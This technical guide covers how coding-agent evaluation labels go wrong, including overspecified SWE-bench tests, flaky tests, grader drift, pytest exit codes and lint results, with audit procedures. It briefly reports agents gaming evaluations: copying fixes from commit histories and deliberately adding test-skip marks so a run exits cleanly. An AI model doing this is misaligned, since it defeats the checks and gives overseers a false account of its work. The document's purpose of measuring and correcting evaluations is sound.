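Aggarwal and Hu collected 344 tasks with known answers to measure the judges' accuracy. Of these, 187 were overspecified. They comprised the 75 repaired Pro tasks and 112 tasks that OpenAI had left out of Verified after all three annotators objected to the tests. The other 157 were fine. Annotators had found no problem with their tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 leaderboard submissions had solved each task, using differing patches. Aggarwal and Hu developed the prompt on 40% of the tasks and scored the other 206 once. Of those 206, the judges flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 fine ones (4%).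 GPT alone flagged 18% of the fine tasks, so requiring the judges to agree removed most of the false alarms.

Across the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 117 of 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of 731 Pro tasks (35%). If the error rates from the validation held for all of Verified, the true share of bad tasks would be (0.234 − 0.043) / (0.893 − 0.043), or about 22%. That assumption is generous because the validation tasks were clear cases. For Pro, nobody knows how often the judges flag good tasks, and they missed 22% of the known bad tasks, more than on Verified.

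The top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged Verified tasks on average and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks also tend to be harder, but the gap exceeds 50 percentage points within each of OpenAI's difficulty levels.

### Relaxing the tests and regrading failed patches

A low solve rate doesn't prove that the failing patches were correct. Aggarwal and Hu therefore took 2,186 patches that had failed evaluation tests, but no regression tests, on 108 of the flagged tasks, and regraded them in three steps:

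1. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the requirements that the task leaves open. It saw the task, the tests, the reference fix and the judges' findings, but no agent's patch, and it could decline.
2. A script accepted the new tests only if the unfixed code still failed at least one of them, the reference fix passed all of them, and patches that had resolved the task before still did.
3. The researchers reran the failed patches.

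The model produced valid tests for 93 tasks and declined the other 15. With the relaxed tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed. In one Django task, a login form no longer sent the browser the maximum username length. The original test required the stored limit to be the integer 255, so it rejected a patch that stored the text "255", even though the resulting web page is identical. The relaxed test checked the page instead, and 22 of the 23 patches that had failed the original test passed.

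Any weaker test will let more patches through, so the study needed a control. Aggarwal and Hu told the model that the tests of 79 unflagged tasks were fine, but that it had to loosen one requirement anyway. This let 120 of 417 failed patches (29%) pass. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120, and the patches Aggarwal and Hu inspected from four of those five fixed the reported case but missed a related one. In another comparison, the model received no findings about any task and could leave the tests alone. It left the tests of all 79 control tasks unchanged, while 49% of the patches on flagged tasks passed. The same model had been one of the two judges, which weakens this confirmation.

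The 61% is an upper bound on the share of correct patches, because a relaxed test can miss a real fault. One pylint issue is a request to store the program's data in a standard folder. The original test required a different folder from the one named in the issue, and none of the 30 submissions passed it. The relaxed test accepts the folder named in the issue but would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

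The published counts also give a rough ceiling for β. If every rescued patch and every original pass is correct, the tests rejected between 8% and 14% of each submission's correct changes. This estimate leaves out tasks that only one judge flagged. The 1,331 rescued patches are 35% of the 3,838 failures among these submissions. Because a strong agent has many more correct changes than failures, a false-fail rate near 10% can mean that as many as a third of its failing labels are wrong.

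### Why METR found only one case in 27

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed the tests, but they also reviewed 31 that had failed, covering 27 issues. They found valid patches among the failures for only one of the 27 issues (3.7%). METR used this result to support treating test failures as real failures.

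With 27 issues, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 18%, so sampling error can't explain the difference from 35% or from OpenAI's 59.4%.

How each study chose its cases explains more. OpenAI picked tasks that o3 kept failing, and faulty tests are most common in such tasks. The judges in Aggarwal and Hu's study flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of submissions solved. The PAIChecker study found mismatches in 41.2% of the tasks that none of 131 agents solved and in 5.7% of those that more than 100 agents solved. METR did not draw its 31 patches at random, but took them from a pilot and a later check. Its choice of projects seems not to matter, since Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 23% of the tasks from METR's three repositories (22 of 95), the same share as in the whole benchmark.

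METR's reviewers also applied a stricter standard, accepting only a third to a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. If 35% of failing patches were correct and maintainers would accept half of those, the reviewers should have found about five valid patches among 27, and the chance of finding one or none would be 4%. If maintainers would accept only a third, that chance would be 16%. Because the selection was also non-random and the 35% was inflated, the results are no longer hard to reconcile. METR's figure still shows that many test failures are real.

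An audit of training tasks provides the best evidence that agents fail tests because of missing requirements as well as difficulty. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*, examined 2,001 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set built like the original SWE-bench, without the human screening that Verified had. Two models read every assertion in the evaluation tests. If either suspected an assertion of requiring something the issue didn't state, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed in that detail, and ran the tests on it. On 1,091 tasks (55%), the tests rejected a fix that a model judged reasonable. In a sample of original tasks, this problem affected 74% of those that a small model never solved in eight attempts and 20% of those it sometimes solved.

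Zhang and colleagues then added the missing requirement to the text of some tasks. The small model's passes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight on those tasks and did not change on unaltered tasks that they measured again. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the model's passes from zero to seven.

### Could the agent have foreseen the failure?

If an agent gives a correct patch a 90% chance of passing, and the patch fails because the tests require a name the task didn't state, the agent has made a bad forecast of the test result. But perhaps nobody with the same information could have made a better one. *AutoRefine*, the Meta study of AI code judges, tested how much a reader can tell from the patch.

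In that study, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent attempted tasks built from Meta's own code changes, each with hidden tests. A reviewing model then saw the title, summary, patch and test result, and had to explain the result or abstain. Across 85 tasks, it abstained on 12 of the 13 failures and none of the 72 passes. It gave the same reason each time, that the patch reads as correct and the failure shows only in the hidden tests.

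Two teams of engineers reviewed 56 of the study's tasks without knowing the results, taking about five minutes for each. Of the 25 failures that the model couldn't explain, the first team missed 23 and the second missed 22. Each team also missed 10 of the 11 failures that the model could explain. They did somewhat better on the 20 passing patches, of which the first team judged 12 correct and the second judged 9 correct.

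This doesn't prove that the failing patches were correct. A patch can look fine and still break code in a file the reviewer never saw, and the study doesn't separate such faults from unfair tests. A working agent also has more information than these reviewers had, because it can search the repository and run the existing tests. If the agent could have found the fault that way, it is fair to call it overconfident.

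Sometimes the task's text suggests that a test may be unfair. When an issue asks for "a clear error" without giving the wording, an agent could guess that a hidden test might require one particular message. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the early estimate of 45% on the qutebrowser task was based on this kind of doubt about an internal key. The text of the two extra SymPy problems gave no such hint, so an agent could allow for them only by expecting some tests to be unfair in general. With β at 10% and α at 20%, an agent that is 95% sure its patch is correct should put its chance of passing at 86.5%.

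Tests that reject correct patches don't fully explain the largest gaps between agents' confidence and their success rates. Correcting for incorrect patches that passed the tests raised GPT-5.2-Codex's measured overconfidence on SWE-bench Pro from 38 percentage points to 48. If the tests also rejected 24% of its correct patches, as Datacurve's audit suggests, its true success rate would be about 33% and its overconfidence about 40 points.

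### Passing an unfair test from memory

A model that saw the original fix during training, which is a form of contamination, can pass an overspecified test by recalling the detail the test requires. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the task doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included a statement that the parameter was introduced around Django 4.1.

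OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each Verified task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the text for some tasks. SWE-bench Pro seemed less affected by memorization, but not free of it. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI added a warning about memorization to GPT-5.5's Pro score in the model's launch announcement. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro for that reason.

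A recalled fix may be correct, so the passing label isn't necessarily wrong. But an agent's confidence on tasks it remembers is weak evidence of its calibration on a company's private code. An unusually high pass rate on flagged tasks is a warning sign of recall, though agents can also pass by following common conventions. Nearly all the top submissions passed the four tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges wrongly flagged.

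### Merged and abandoned changes as labels

Where no tests exist, a team might label a change by whether it was merged or abandoned. AutoRefine examined 512 changes by an agent that optimizes performance at Meta, treating merged changes as passes and abandoned ones as failures. The reviewing model could not explain the outcome for 60% of changes abandoned after review, 32% of those abandoned as drafts and 5.5% of merged ones.

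Reviewers' comments suggest why. When reviewers gave a reason for abandoning a change, they cited a problem visible in the code for 13 of the 19 changes that the model could explain, but for only 14 of the 38 that it couldn't. Other changes were duplicates, or a bot closed them because they were old. An abandoned change is therefore much weaker evidence of a fault than a failed test.

Meta uses these abstentions to clean the labels before it tunes an AI judge. When the researchers flipped 25% of the merge labels, this filter cut the share of wrong labels to 20%. On test labels it cut the share to 14%, but discarding every failing label would have worked as well. The filter also kept most of the failing changes that the researchers had relabeled as passes. Tuning on the cleaned merge labels raised the judge's chance-corrected agreement with actual outcomes from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 recent changes,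 but agreement fell from 0.50 to about zero on 16 older ones.

The same filter would distort a calibration study. The agent succeeded on 85% of the 85 tasks with hidden tests. Dropping the 12 unexplained failures would raise its success rate to 99%, and an agent with 95% confidence would appear 4 points underconfident instead of 10 points overconfident.

### Repairing a task

An evaluator who confirms that a test is overspecified can loosen the test or add the missing requirement to the task. Adding the requirement means running the agent again and asking for a new confidence estimate, since the old one referred to a different task. It can also give away part of the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* describes a SWE-bench Pro task that requires a new function in the automation tool Ansible. A hint with only the function's name, file and signature is enough to prevent a name mismatch.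 The full hint also gives the shell command to run and the error to raise, and is thirteen times as long. On 131 Pro tasks, GPT 5.6 Luna solved 69.5% when the hints covered only names shared by the fix and the tests, and at most 72.5% when they covered many more.

Loosening a test lets the evaluator regrade old patches, but can also make the test pass incorrect ones. DeepSWE's tests are designed to accept any working implementation. *Veritas* (2026) removed one piece of the reference fix at a time and found that on 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete version still received full marks. The same check is worth running on any loosened test.

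### Auditing a sample of failures

1. Draw failing runs at random within each confidence group, and limit how many come from one task. Don't start with the tasks that every agent fails, because their error rate will be far too high for the rest.
2. Separate runs without a usable patch, which are real failures if the question was whether the agent would succeed. Rerun the reference fix to catch failures caused by the environment, which the next section covers.
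3. Find the exact assertion that failed. In Aggarwal and Hu's data, 90% of failing patches on flagged tasks failed only evaluation tests, compared with 51% on unflagged tasks, so those failures deserve the closest look. Include some regression failures too.
4. Decide whether the task states the requirement, the repository settles it, or neither does. Give the reviewer access to the repository, and have them make this decision before reading the reference fix.
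5. If neither settles it, loosen only that requirement and rerun the patch. Check that the unfixed code still fails and the reference fix still passes.
6. Examine a patch that now passes as carefully as any other pass. It may have a second fault, possibly in the behavior that the loosened test no longer checks.
7. Have two people judge the patch as in the audit of passes, and ask them to record separately whether the agent could have foreseen the test's requirement.
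8. Combine the result with an audit of passes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 runs pass and 400 fail, and random audits find that 10% of the passes are wrong and 20% of the failures are correct. Then 540 correct changes passed and 80 failed, so β is 80/620, or 13%. The false-pass rate α is 60/380, or 16%, and the true success rate is 62%.
9. Keep the original test label beside the reviewers' verdict, even when the test was unfair.

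## Handling flaky tests and changing environments

On container-based benchmarks, rerunning the same tests on the same patch nearly always gives the same result. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) repeated 1,929 archived evaluations from SWE-bench Verified. Only 2 gave mixed results, while 23 consistently disagreed with the recorded label. On such benchmarks, changes to the grader therefore seem to affect more labels than flaky tests do. Most of the variation an evaluator sees between runs comes from the agent and isn't a labelling error.

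### Three reasons for a changed result

An agent may resolve a task on Monday and fail it on Friday. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) treats a score as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer, any of which can vary. An evaluator can find out which of these caused the difference by varying one at a time and holding the others fixed.

| Possible cause | How to check | Effect on the label |
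|---|---|---|
| Flaky test | Run the same tests on the same patch several times in one environment | The label depends partly on luck |
| Different patch | Run the agent again on the same task | Each patch has its own label, and both labels can be right |
| Drift | Run an old patch in the current grader | The label is stable but depends on when and where the grader ran |

An agent's outcome on the same task often changes between runs. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, ran the same agent twice on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Both runs had the same outcome on 84% of tasks with DeepSeek-V3, 80% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 88% with MiniMax-M2.5. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The share of tasks solved differed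 by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a configuration's best and worst runs. With the model DeepSWE-preview, five attempts would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of tasks would have both a pass and a failure.

Setting the model's temperature (the randomness in its choice of words) to zero doesn't prevent runs from differing, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small numerical differences. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a model working on a Django task wrote the same first 93 tokens both times before the runs diverged. One run searched a single file and inserted the new method in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

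If an agent solves a task in six attempts out of ten, 60% is the right forecast before it starts, even if the graded attempt fails. Over many tasks, one attempt per task gives an unbiased check of such forecasts. Repeated attempts make the check less noisy and show whether the forecasts follow the success rates of individual tasks. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) runs every model five times for a similar reason. When the agent gives its confidence after finishing the work, each new patch needs its own confidence and its own pass/fail label.

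### What makes a test flaky

In 2014, Luo and colleagues classified the causes of flaky tests in 51 Apache projects. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) summarizes those causes as race conditions, external dependencies and tests that depend on stored state. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two parallel operations finishes first. Studies of flaky tests also list these causes:

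- **Order.** The test expects items in a fixed order from a collection that doesn't guarantee one.
- **Leftover state.** An earlier test leaves a file or database entry behind, and a later test trips over it.
- **Time.** The test depends on the clock or time zone, or has a time limit that a busy machine sometimes exceeds.
- **Randomness.** The test uses random values without fixing the seed.
- **Numerical precision.** The accepted range is too narrow for ordinary rounding differences.

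*Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026), a study of repaired flaky tests at SAP, concludes that a classification of flaky tests has to allow more than one cause per test.

An evaluator who uses a language model to strengthen a weak test suite may add flaky tests to it. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and a Mistral model extend the test suites of four database systems, then ran the tests repeatedly. The new tests were slightly more likely to be flaky than the existing ones. Of the 115 flaky tests the researchers inspected, 72 relied on an order the database doesn't guarantee. The models also copied flakiness from their examples. When the researchers planted a flaky assertion in the original test files, it appeared in two-thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA and half of those for MySQL.

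That study confirmed flakiness by running the tests, but a much larger comparison from July 2026 reports only suspected flakiness. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) searched 179,732 agent-written and 24,941 human-written files for code patterns that often make tests unstable, such as random values, file access and fixed delays. The rate of these patterns was 0.44 for all the agent files, 0.41 for a random subset of them as large as the human set, and 0.30 for the human files. The researchers planned to run samples of the suspicious tests 100 times each but report no results.

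The rate is also unclear, because the paper defines it both as the share of tests with an indicator and as the number of indicators in a file. The rates for the separate patterns add up to only about 11% in the random subset, so 0.41 is more likely a count per file. A test can also open a file or read the clock without being flaky. The study is weak evidence that agents write more flaky tests, and it doesn't show that 41% of their tests are flaky.

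### Published rates and what they count

A flakiness rate can be a share of tests, runs, failures or whole tasks, and these rates aren't interchangeable. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* cites a study of projects on Travis, a service that runs tests automatically after each code change. In that study, 18% of test-suite executions failed and 13% of those failures were flaky, so about 2.3% of all executions failed because of flakiness. Berndt and colleagues cite a flakiness rate from Google, and *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a range for large software projects.

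*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes running each coding task's test suite three times before using the task for training. This check removed 166 tasks from SWE-Gym and kept 2,272. Most of the discarded tasks had tests that depended on set iteration order, randomized hashes or hidden time-zone conversions.

| Setting | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Projects on Travis | Failed test-suite executions | 13% were flaky |
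| Large software projects | Test failures | 2% to 16% were flaky |
| Google | Automated test runs after code changes | 3.5% failed because of flakiness |
| SWE-Gym | Tasks | 6.8% gave different results within three runs |
| SWE-bench Verified, Ding's replay | Evaluations of one patch | 0.1% gave different results within three runs |

Flaky tests can also persist for a long time. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) found 62 flaky tests across 23 releases of Qiskit Terra, a quantum-computing library. Fifty-two of them were flaky in more than one release, most often in five. A list of known flaky tests therefore stays useful when a benchmark adds tasks from a later version of the same project.

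### How small failure rates add up

Because every listed test must pass, rare failures accumulate. If each of *n* tests independently fails for no good reason with probability *q*, a correct patch gets a failing label with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If 200 tests each fail spuriously and independently once in 1,000 runs, the chance that a correct patch fails at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. At the same rate per test, a typical SWE-bench task, with one evaluation test and 51 regression tests, would fail a correct patch about 5% of the time. If 80% of an agent's patches are correct, these false failures would lower its measured success rate by about 4 percentage points.

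Running the tests three times and taking the majority reduces the error. With a spurious failure rate *p* of 5%, at least two of three independent runs fail with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

Repeated runs may not be independent, which makes a majority vote less effective. Suppose correct patches fail 5% of runs overall. If an outside service is down during all three runs in 2% of cases, and the other failures are independent, a majority vote still gives about 2.3% of correct patches a failing label. The vote also fails if the flakiness is concentrated in a few tasks. If one task in ten has tests that fail half the time and the rest are stable, the average failure rate is again 5%. A majority of three still fails half the time on the unstable tasks, so the average stays at 5%.

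A more lenient rule is to pass the patch if any run passes. This nearly eliminates spurious failures, but it also gives wrong patches more chances to pass. The next table compares a correct patch that fails 5% of runs with a wrong patch that passes 20% of runs, perhaps because its fault appears only when two operations finish in a certain order.

| Rule | Correct patch labelled as failing | Wrong patch labelled as passing |
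|---|---|---|
| Single run | 5% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 10% |
| Any of three passes | 0.01% | 49% |
| All three pass | 14% | 0.8% |

Many teams adopt the lenient rule without noticing, by rerunning only the failures and accepting a pass. The rule is even more lenient when the script retries each test separately, since a patch can then pass without ever passing all the tests in one run. Ding and colleagues found a patch that was officially graded as failing on SWE-bench Pro but passed one of their runs and failed all the others. The lenient rule would have relabelled it as a pass.

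### Re-executing 1,929 archived evaluations

Ding and colleagues used the public archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that do well on SWE-bench Verified. The archive holds the patches and verdicts from 6,006 evaluations on 200 tasks. The researchers reran the tests on the 1,929 patches from 15 agent versions, including the best ones. They tested each patch three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor, always in a fresh container without network access.

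Only two evaluations gave mixed results in the four-processor runs, both on the same task from the documentation tool Sphinx. They were also the only ones whose majority verdict changed when processing power was scarce. If the evaluations were independent, the 95% upper limit on the share of unstable ones would be 0.33%. However, the evaluations cover only three projects, and many are of different patches for the same task.

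The other 23 disagreements (1.2%) appeared in all six runs on the original machine:

| Evaluations | Task | Archived label | New result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | One Astropy task | Fail | Pass | A later version of the benchmark had removed a test from the required list |
| 9 | Two Sphinx tasks | Pass | Fail | The tests fetch a web page, and the replay had no network |
| 7 | One Django task | Fail | Pass | Unknown |

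One of the researchers then repeated all 11,574 runs on a second machine. The seven Django patches, which had passed all 42 runs on the first machine, failed all 42 on the second, with the same kind of database error as in the archive. The archived labels for these patches were therefore reproducible only on the second machine. The recorded patches and code versions matched, and nobody has established which verdict is correct. Rerunning these patches on the first machine, even a hundred times, would not have revealed the problem.

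Another comparison on the second machine used container images that SWE-bench's maintainers had rebuilt. The rebuilt images changed 16 of the 1,929 majority verdicts (0.8%). Eight of the changes were on Astropy patches, which failed every run with the old images and passed every run with the new ones. The old images contained version 7.4.0 of the test runner pytest and the rebuilt ones 7.1.2, and the old logs show errors in the test suites. The pytest version is a likely cause, but Ding and colleagues didn't change it alone to check. Most of the other changes involved timing-sensitive tests.

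None of this changed the archive's main conclusions. The best agent version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, and the two unstable evaluations could reduce that lead only from 13 tasks to 12. If the lead had been smaller, they might have changed which version ranked first. For calibration, wrong labels on 1.2% of runs can move average overconfidence by at most 1.2 percentage points, and by less if opposite errors cancel. They could have a larger effect within a small group of runs with similar confidence, since all 23 disagreements came from four tasks.

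### Graders that change or reject good patches

Updating the grading software can distort results more than any flaky test. When Ding and colleagues ran SWE-bench version 5.0.2 on the archive's logs, it returned "not found" for all 6,006 because the old logs lacked the markers it requires around test output. An evaluator who counted "not found" as a failure would have recorded a success rate of zero. Once the researchers added the markers, the new version gave the same result as the old one for every pass and failure.

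A home-made grader can go wrong in similar ways. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes one that failed the reference fix every time on 23 of 50 SWE-bench tasks. Nine of these tasks came from Django and SymPy, which don't use the test runner that the grader called. On another seven, pytest generated test names that differed from the benchmark's list, so the grader couldn't match them. The researchers dropped all Django and SymPy tasks and one task that needed the network, and added 15 others whose reference fixes passed. They also pinned the exact container image for every task in the final set.

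The benchmark's name alone doesn't identify the grader, because the grader can change between versions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports changes to the instructions and tests, images without the project's later history, and a new script for applying the tests. The same patch could therefore get different labels from the two versions.

Some teams cut off network access during grading so that results don't depend on outside servers. The grader then needs a local copy of every software package that a patch might use, and the natural way to build this cache is to include the packages that the reference fix uses. Ding and colleagues tested such a cache on 11 Go tasks from SWE-bench Pro, chosen because their reference fixes changed the project's dependencies. The reference fix passed on all 11 tasks, but the cache caused failures in 6 of 15 agent patches that the benchmark had accepted. On one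 task, patches from three models used versions of a small library that the reference fix doesn't need. All six patches passed again once the researchers supplied the missing packages.

The 40% rejection rate applies only to this hand-picked sample. In the main experiment, the researchers switched off the network without adding a cache, and all 59 Go patches that this could have affected still passed. The cache's rejections matter because they are stable false fails, much like those from an overspecified test. Neither repeated runs nor the reference fix would reveal them.

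The main experiment also included 112 patches that had officially failed SWE-bench Pro. Nine of them (8%) passed every run in every configuration, and the researchers didn't investigate why. In their study of relaxed tests, Aggarwal and Hu avoided this problem by ignoring any patch whose published failure they couldn't reproduce. Otherwise, they could have concluded that relaxing a test made a patch pass when it already passed the original test.

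A grader can also be consistently wrong from the start. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examines 4,320 runs of τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks. The benchmark's scoring function applies the reference solution to the database to compute the expected result, and doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. Chen's own script read the database after that step, so it often compared the reference solution with itself. The script recorded 4,194 database passes, but replaying the agents' actions on a clean database gave 2,883.

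### Why containers show so little flakiness

Only two of the 1,929 evaluations in Ding's sample gave mixed results within three runs. If each test had failed spuriously once in 1,000 runs, and each task had the typical 52 tests, about 110 of the 769 evaluations recorded as passes would have done so. A spurious failure rate of one in 1,000 is therefore far too high for these tasks, though it may be realistic elsewhere.

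Selection probably explains much of the difference. Benchmark builders discard tasks whose reference fix doesn't pass, and people screened the tasks in Verified. Some newer benchmarks check for flakiness directly. *REAP* (2026), for example, describes running each candidate test several times before accepting it. SWE-Gym had no human screening, and 6.8% of its tasks failed the three-run check.

Benchmark tests also run under easier conditions than tests at a company like SAP. Each benchmark run starts in a fresh container with fixed package versions and usually covers only the test files that one pull request edited. SAP runs its larger tests in parallel on more than 1,000 servers, where hardware faults and competition for resources can cause failures. A company's test run may also include far more tests, which would raise the chance that at least one flaky test fails during the run.

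The measured rate of flakiness is low partly because of how it was measured. A patch that always fails one required test is labeled as failing even if its other tests are flaky, so most kinds of flakiness can show up only in patches that would otherwise pass. Three runs on one machine also miss rare failures, and Ding and colleagues classified the effects of the missing network as drift, not flakiness. The 0.1% rate may not apply to patches graded on a company's own test servers.

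### Running and recording the tests

1. **Run the reference fix and an empty patch repeatedly before any agent starts.** The reference fix must pass every time, and the empty patch, which changes nothing, must fail every time. An empty patch that sometimes passes is a warning of false passes. Ten clean runs still leave room for a spurious failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence, and it takes 59 to bring that limit down to 5%. For the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, 59 runs would take about 30 hours on a 16-core machine.
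2. **Try some other correct patches too.** Patches that an earlier version of the grader accepted will do. They can expose a cache or setting that works only for the reference fix.
3. **Pin the environment.** Identify each container image by its digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents, because a name such as "latest" can point to a different image next month. SWE-bench's maintainers replaced the "latest" images for all 200 tasks in Ding's study in August 2026. Record the versions of the grading software, the test list and every installed package, along with the machine, its limits and its network access.
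4. **Run every agent patch three times.** Use a fresh container each time, and treat passes and failures alike. Keep the result of every test in every run.
5. **Investigate mixed results.** Run the reference fix many times on the test that changed its verdict. If the reference fix also fails sometimes, the test or environment is probably at fault. If only the agent's patch does, the patch may contain a real intermittent bug, and a majority vote would hide it.
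6. **Keep "unresolved" as a third label.** Use it when the cause of a mixed result remains unclear, the environment broke, or the log contains no usable test results. SWE-bench uses the same word for an ordinary failure, so the record should define it. Bhardwaj proposes a similar "inconclusive" verdict for agents when there have been too few runs to decide.
7. **Report the scores with the unresolved runs counted both ways.** Suppose 600 of 1,000 runs pass, 370 fail and 30 are unresolved. The success rate is then between 60% and 63%, and an agent with a mean confidence of 75% is overconfident by 12 to 15 points. Dropping the 30 runs would hide this range and could remove the projects that are hardest to test.
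8. **Check for drift whenever the grader changes.** Start by regrading the old logs, which is cheap and isolates changes to the test list or the grading software. In Ding's study this reproduced 5,999 of the 6,006 archived verdicts and traced the other seven to the revised Astropy list. Then rerun a sample of old patches, on a second machine if possible, and keep both the old and new labels with their dates.

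## Reading exit codes and lint output

Teams without a benchmark's grading script often label an agent's change by whether a command succeeded or a linter reported problems. A command can succeed without running any tests. Lint output is highly repeatable, but it is weak evidence that AI-written code works or is secure.

### What an exit code of zero asserts

By convention, an exit code of zero means the process reported no error, and each program defines what its nonzero codes mean. A script that runs several commands usually returns only the last command's exit code.

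pytest's *Exit codes* lists seven values for the Python test runner:

| Code | Documented meaning | Complication for a label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All tests passed | Skipped tests and expected failures also give 0 |
| 1 | Some tests failed | They may have failed before the patch too |
| 2 | The user interrupted the run | A test file that can't be imported also gives 2 |
| 3 | Internal error | pytest itself broke |
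| 4 | Wrong command-line usage | A misspelled file name also gives 4 |
| 5 | No tests collected | The path or filter may be wrong |
| 6 | Too many warnings | Every test may have passed |

The list of exit codes for pytest 9.0 stops at 5, so a script should record which version it ran. In tasks like the pylint one, pytest returns code 2 when a patch with a differently named helper function stops the test file from loading. A script that treats code 2 as an interruption would discard a run that the benchmark counts as a failure.

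An exit code of zero doesn't always mean the tests passed, even when pytest works as documented. Developers mark tests to be skipped when, for example, a database is missing, and a run that skips all 50 of its tests exits with zero, just as it would if they had all passed. Agents sometimes add such marks on purpose, which the next section covers. The command `pytest | tee results.log` saves the output to a file, but by default the shell returns the status of `tee`, which is zero as long as it can write the file, even if tests fail. Bash's `pipefail` option prevents this.

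A non-zero exit code can also have little to do with the patch. Linux's `timeout` command normally returns 124 when it stops a program, whether the cause was an endless loop in the patch or a busy machine.

Crashes can even look like passes. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a release test that stored a program's exit code but never read it. The test checked only whether everything the program printed was on an expected list. A program that crashed printed nothing, so it passed. In the same project, the type checker had never run, because it was scheduled after the tests and a failed test step ended the job.

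*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) reports a release gate that stayed green for about two weeks although one of its data stores had never been set up. In one run, neither of its two false-alarm checks ran, and only six of its eight consistency checks did. The gate looked for violations only among the checks that had produced a result, so missing results counted as passes. After Jeon added a third outcome, "unable to determine", and compared the number of checks run with the number defined, the next build failed.

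### From raw result to label

The label should come from the status of each test, which pytest can write to an XML file with its `--junitxml` option. The list of required tests must come from the task, because a test that never ran may not appear in the report.

The per-test report needs checking too. UTBoost (Yu et al.) found that correcting SWE-bench's log-reading script changed the recorded test lists for 54% of tasks in Verified and 55% in Lite. In one Django task, the original script misread 55 regression tests.

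| Raw result | Label |
|---|---|
| Every required test ran and passed, whatever the exit code | Pass |
| A required test failed, but passes with the reference fix | Fail |
| The patch doesn't apply or breaks compilation | Fail |
| The patch stops a test file from loading | Fail, and check whether the test is overspecified |
| A required test is skipped, missing or marked as an expected failure | Fail if only the patch causes this, otherwise unresolved |
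| No tests collected, or a wrong command | Unresolved until someone repairs the command |
| Timeout or crash | Fail if it recurs with the patch and never with the reference fix, otherwise unresolved |
| No usable log | Unresolved |

SWE-bench counts every missing test as a failure. An evaluator who follows this rule should at least report how many failures came from missing tests. *Beyond Pass Rate* (Arefin, 2026), a study of 325,343 attempts at LeetCode problems, requeued attempts that hit network errors or similar breakdowns instead of counting them as wrong answers.

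### What the static tools check

Compilers, type checkers, linters and security scanners all inspect code without running the tests.

| Tool | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Grammar and, in languages such as Java, types | A wrong calculation |
| Type checker (mypy, pyright) | Whether values fit their declared or inferred types | A wrong value of the right type |
| Linter (Pylint, ESLint) | Patterns that suggest mistakes, poor style or needless complexity | A missing requirement |
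| Security scanner (Bandit, Semgrep, CodeQL) | Patterns and data flows that suggest known weaknesses | A missing permission check |

How much a clean result means depends on the settings. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) treats a zero exit code from mypy as "no type errors", but runs it with an option that ignores missing imports. That option avoids false alarms on isolated snippets, but would also hide an import of a nonexistent library. A type checker also has less to check when code has no annotations. *Combining Type Inference and Automated Unit Test Generation for Python* (2025) cites a survey of 9,655 Python projects in which only about 7% used annotations.

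The leap-year function shows that correct code can have more lint findings than faulty code. With default settings, Pylint reports missing documentation in both the correct five-line version and the faulty one that checks only for divisibility by 4, but it also reports an unnecessary `else` in the correct version.

### Forecasting the lint result itself

"The linter will report nothing" is still a good event to forecast. If the code, tool version, rules and settings are fixed, the result is nearly deterministic, so the label has almost no error.

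A tool's output can vary a lot between versions. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran several releases of security scanners on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects. The 2021 release of CodeQL flagged 7% of the snapshots it could evaluate, and the 2026 release flagged 21%. The rules and the way CodeQL read the code also changed between the two releases. An agent whose forecasts were well calibrated against one release would look badly calibrated against the other.

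The event should also require a complete analysis. In the same study, 79% of Semgrep's runs contained parsing or timeout messages, yet every run reported success. A precise question would therefore be whether the named linter version will finish without such messages and report no new findings after the patch. If the agent can run the linter before it answers, its score will mostly reflect whether it ran the linter.

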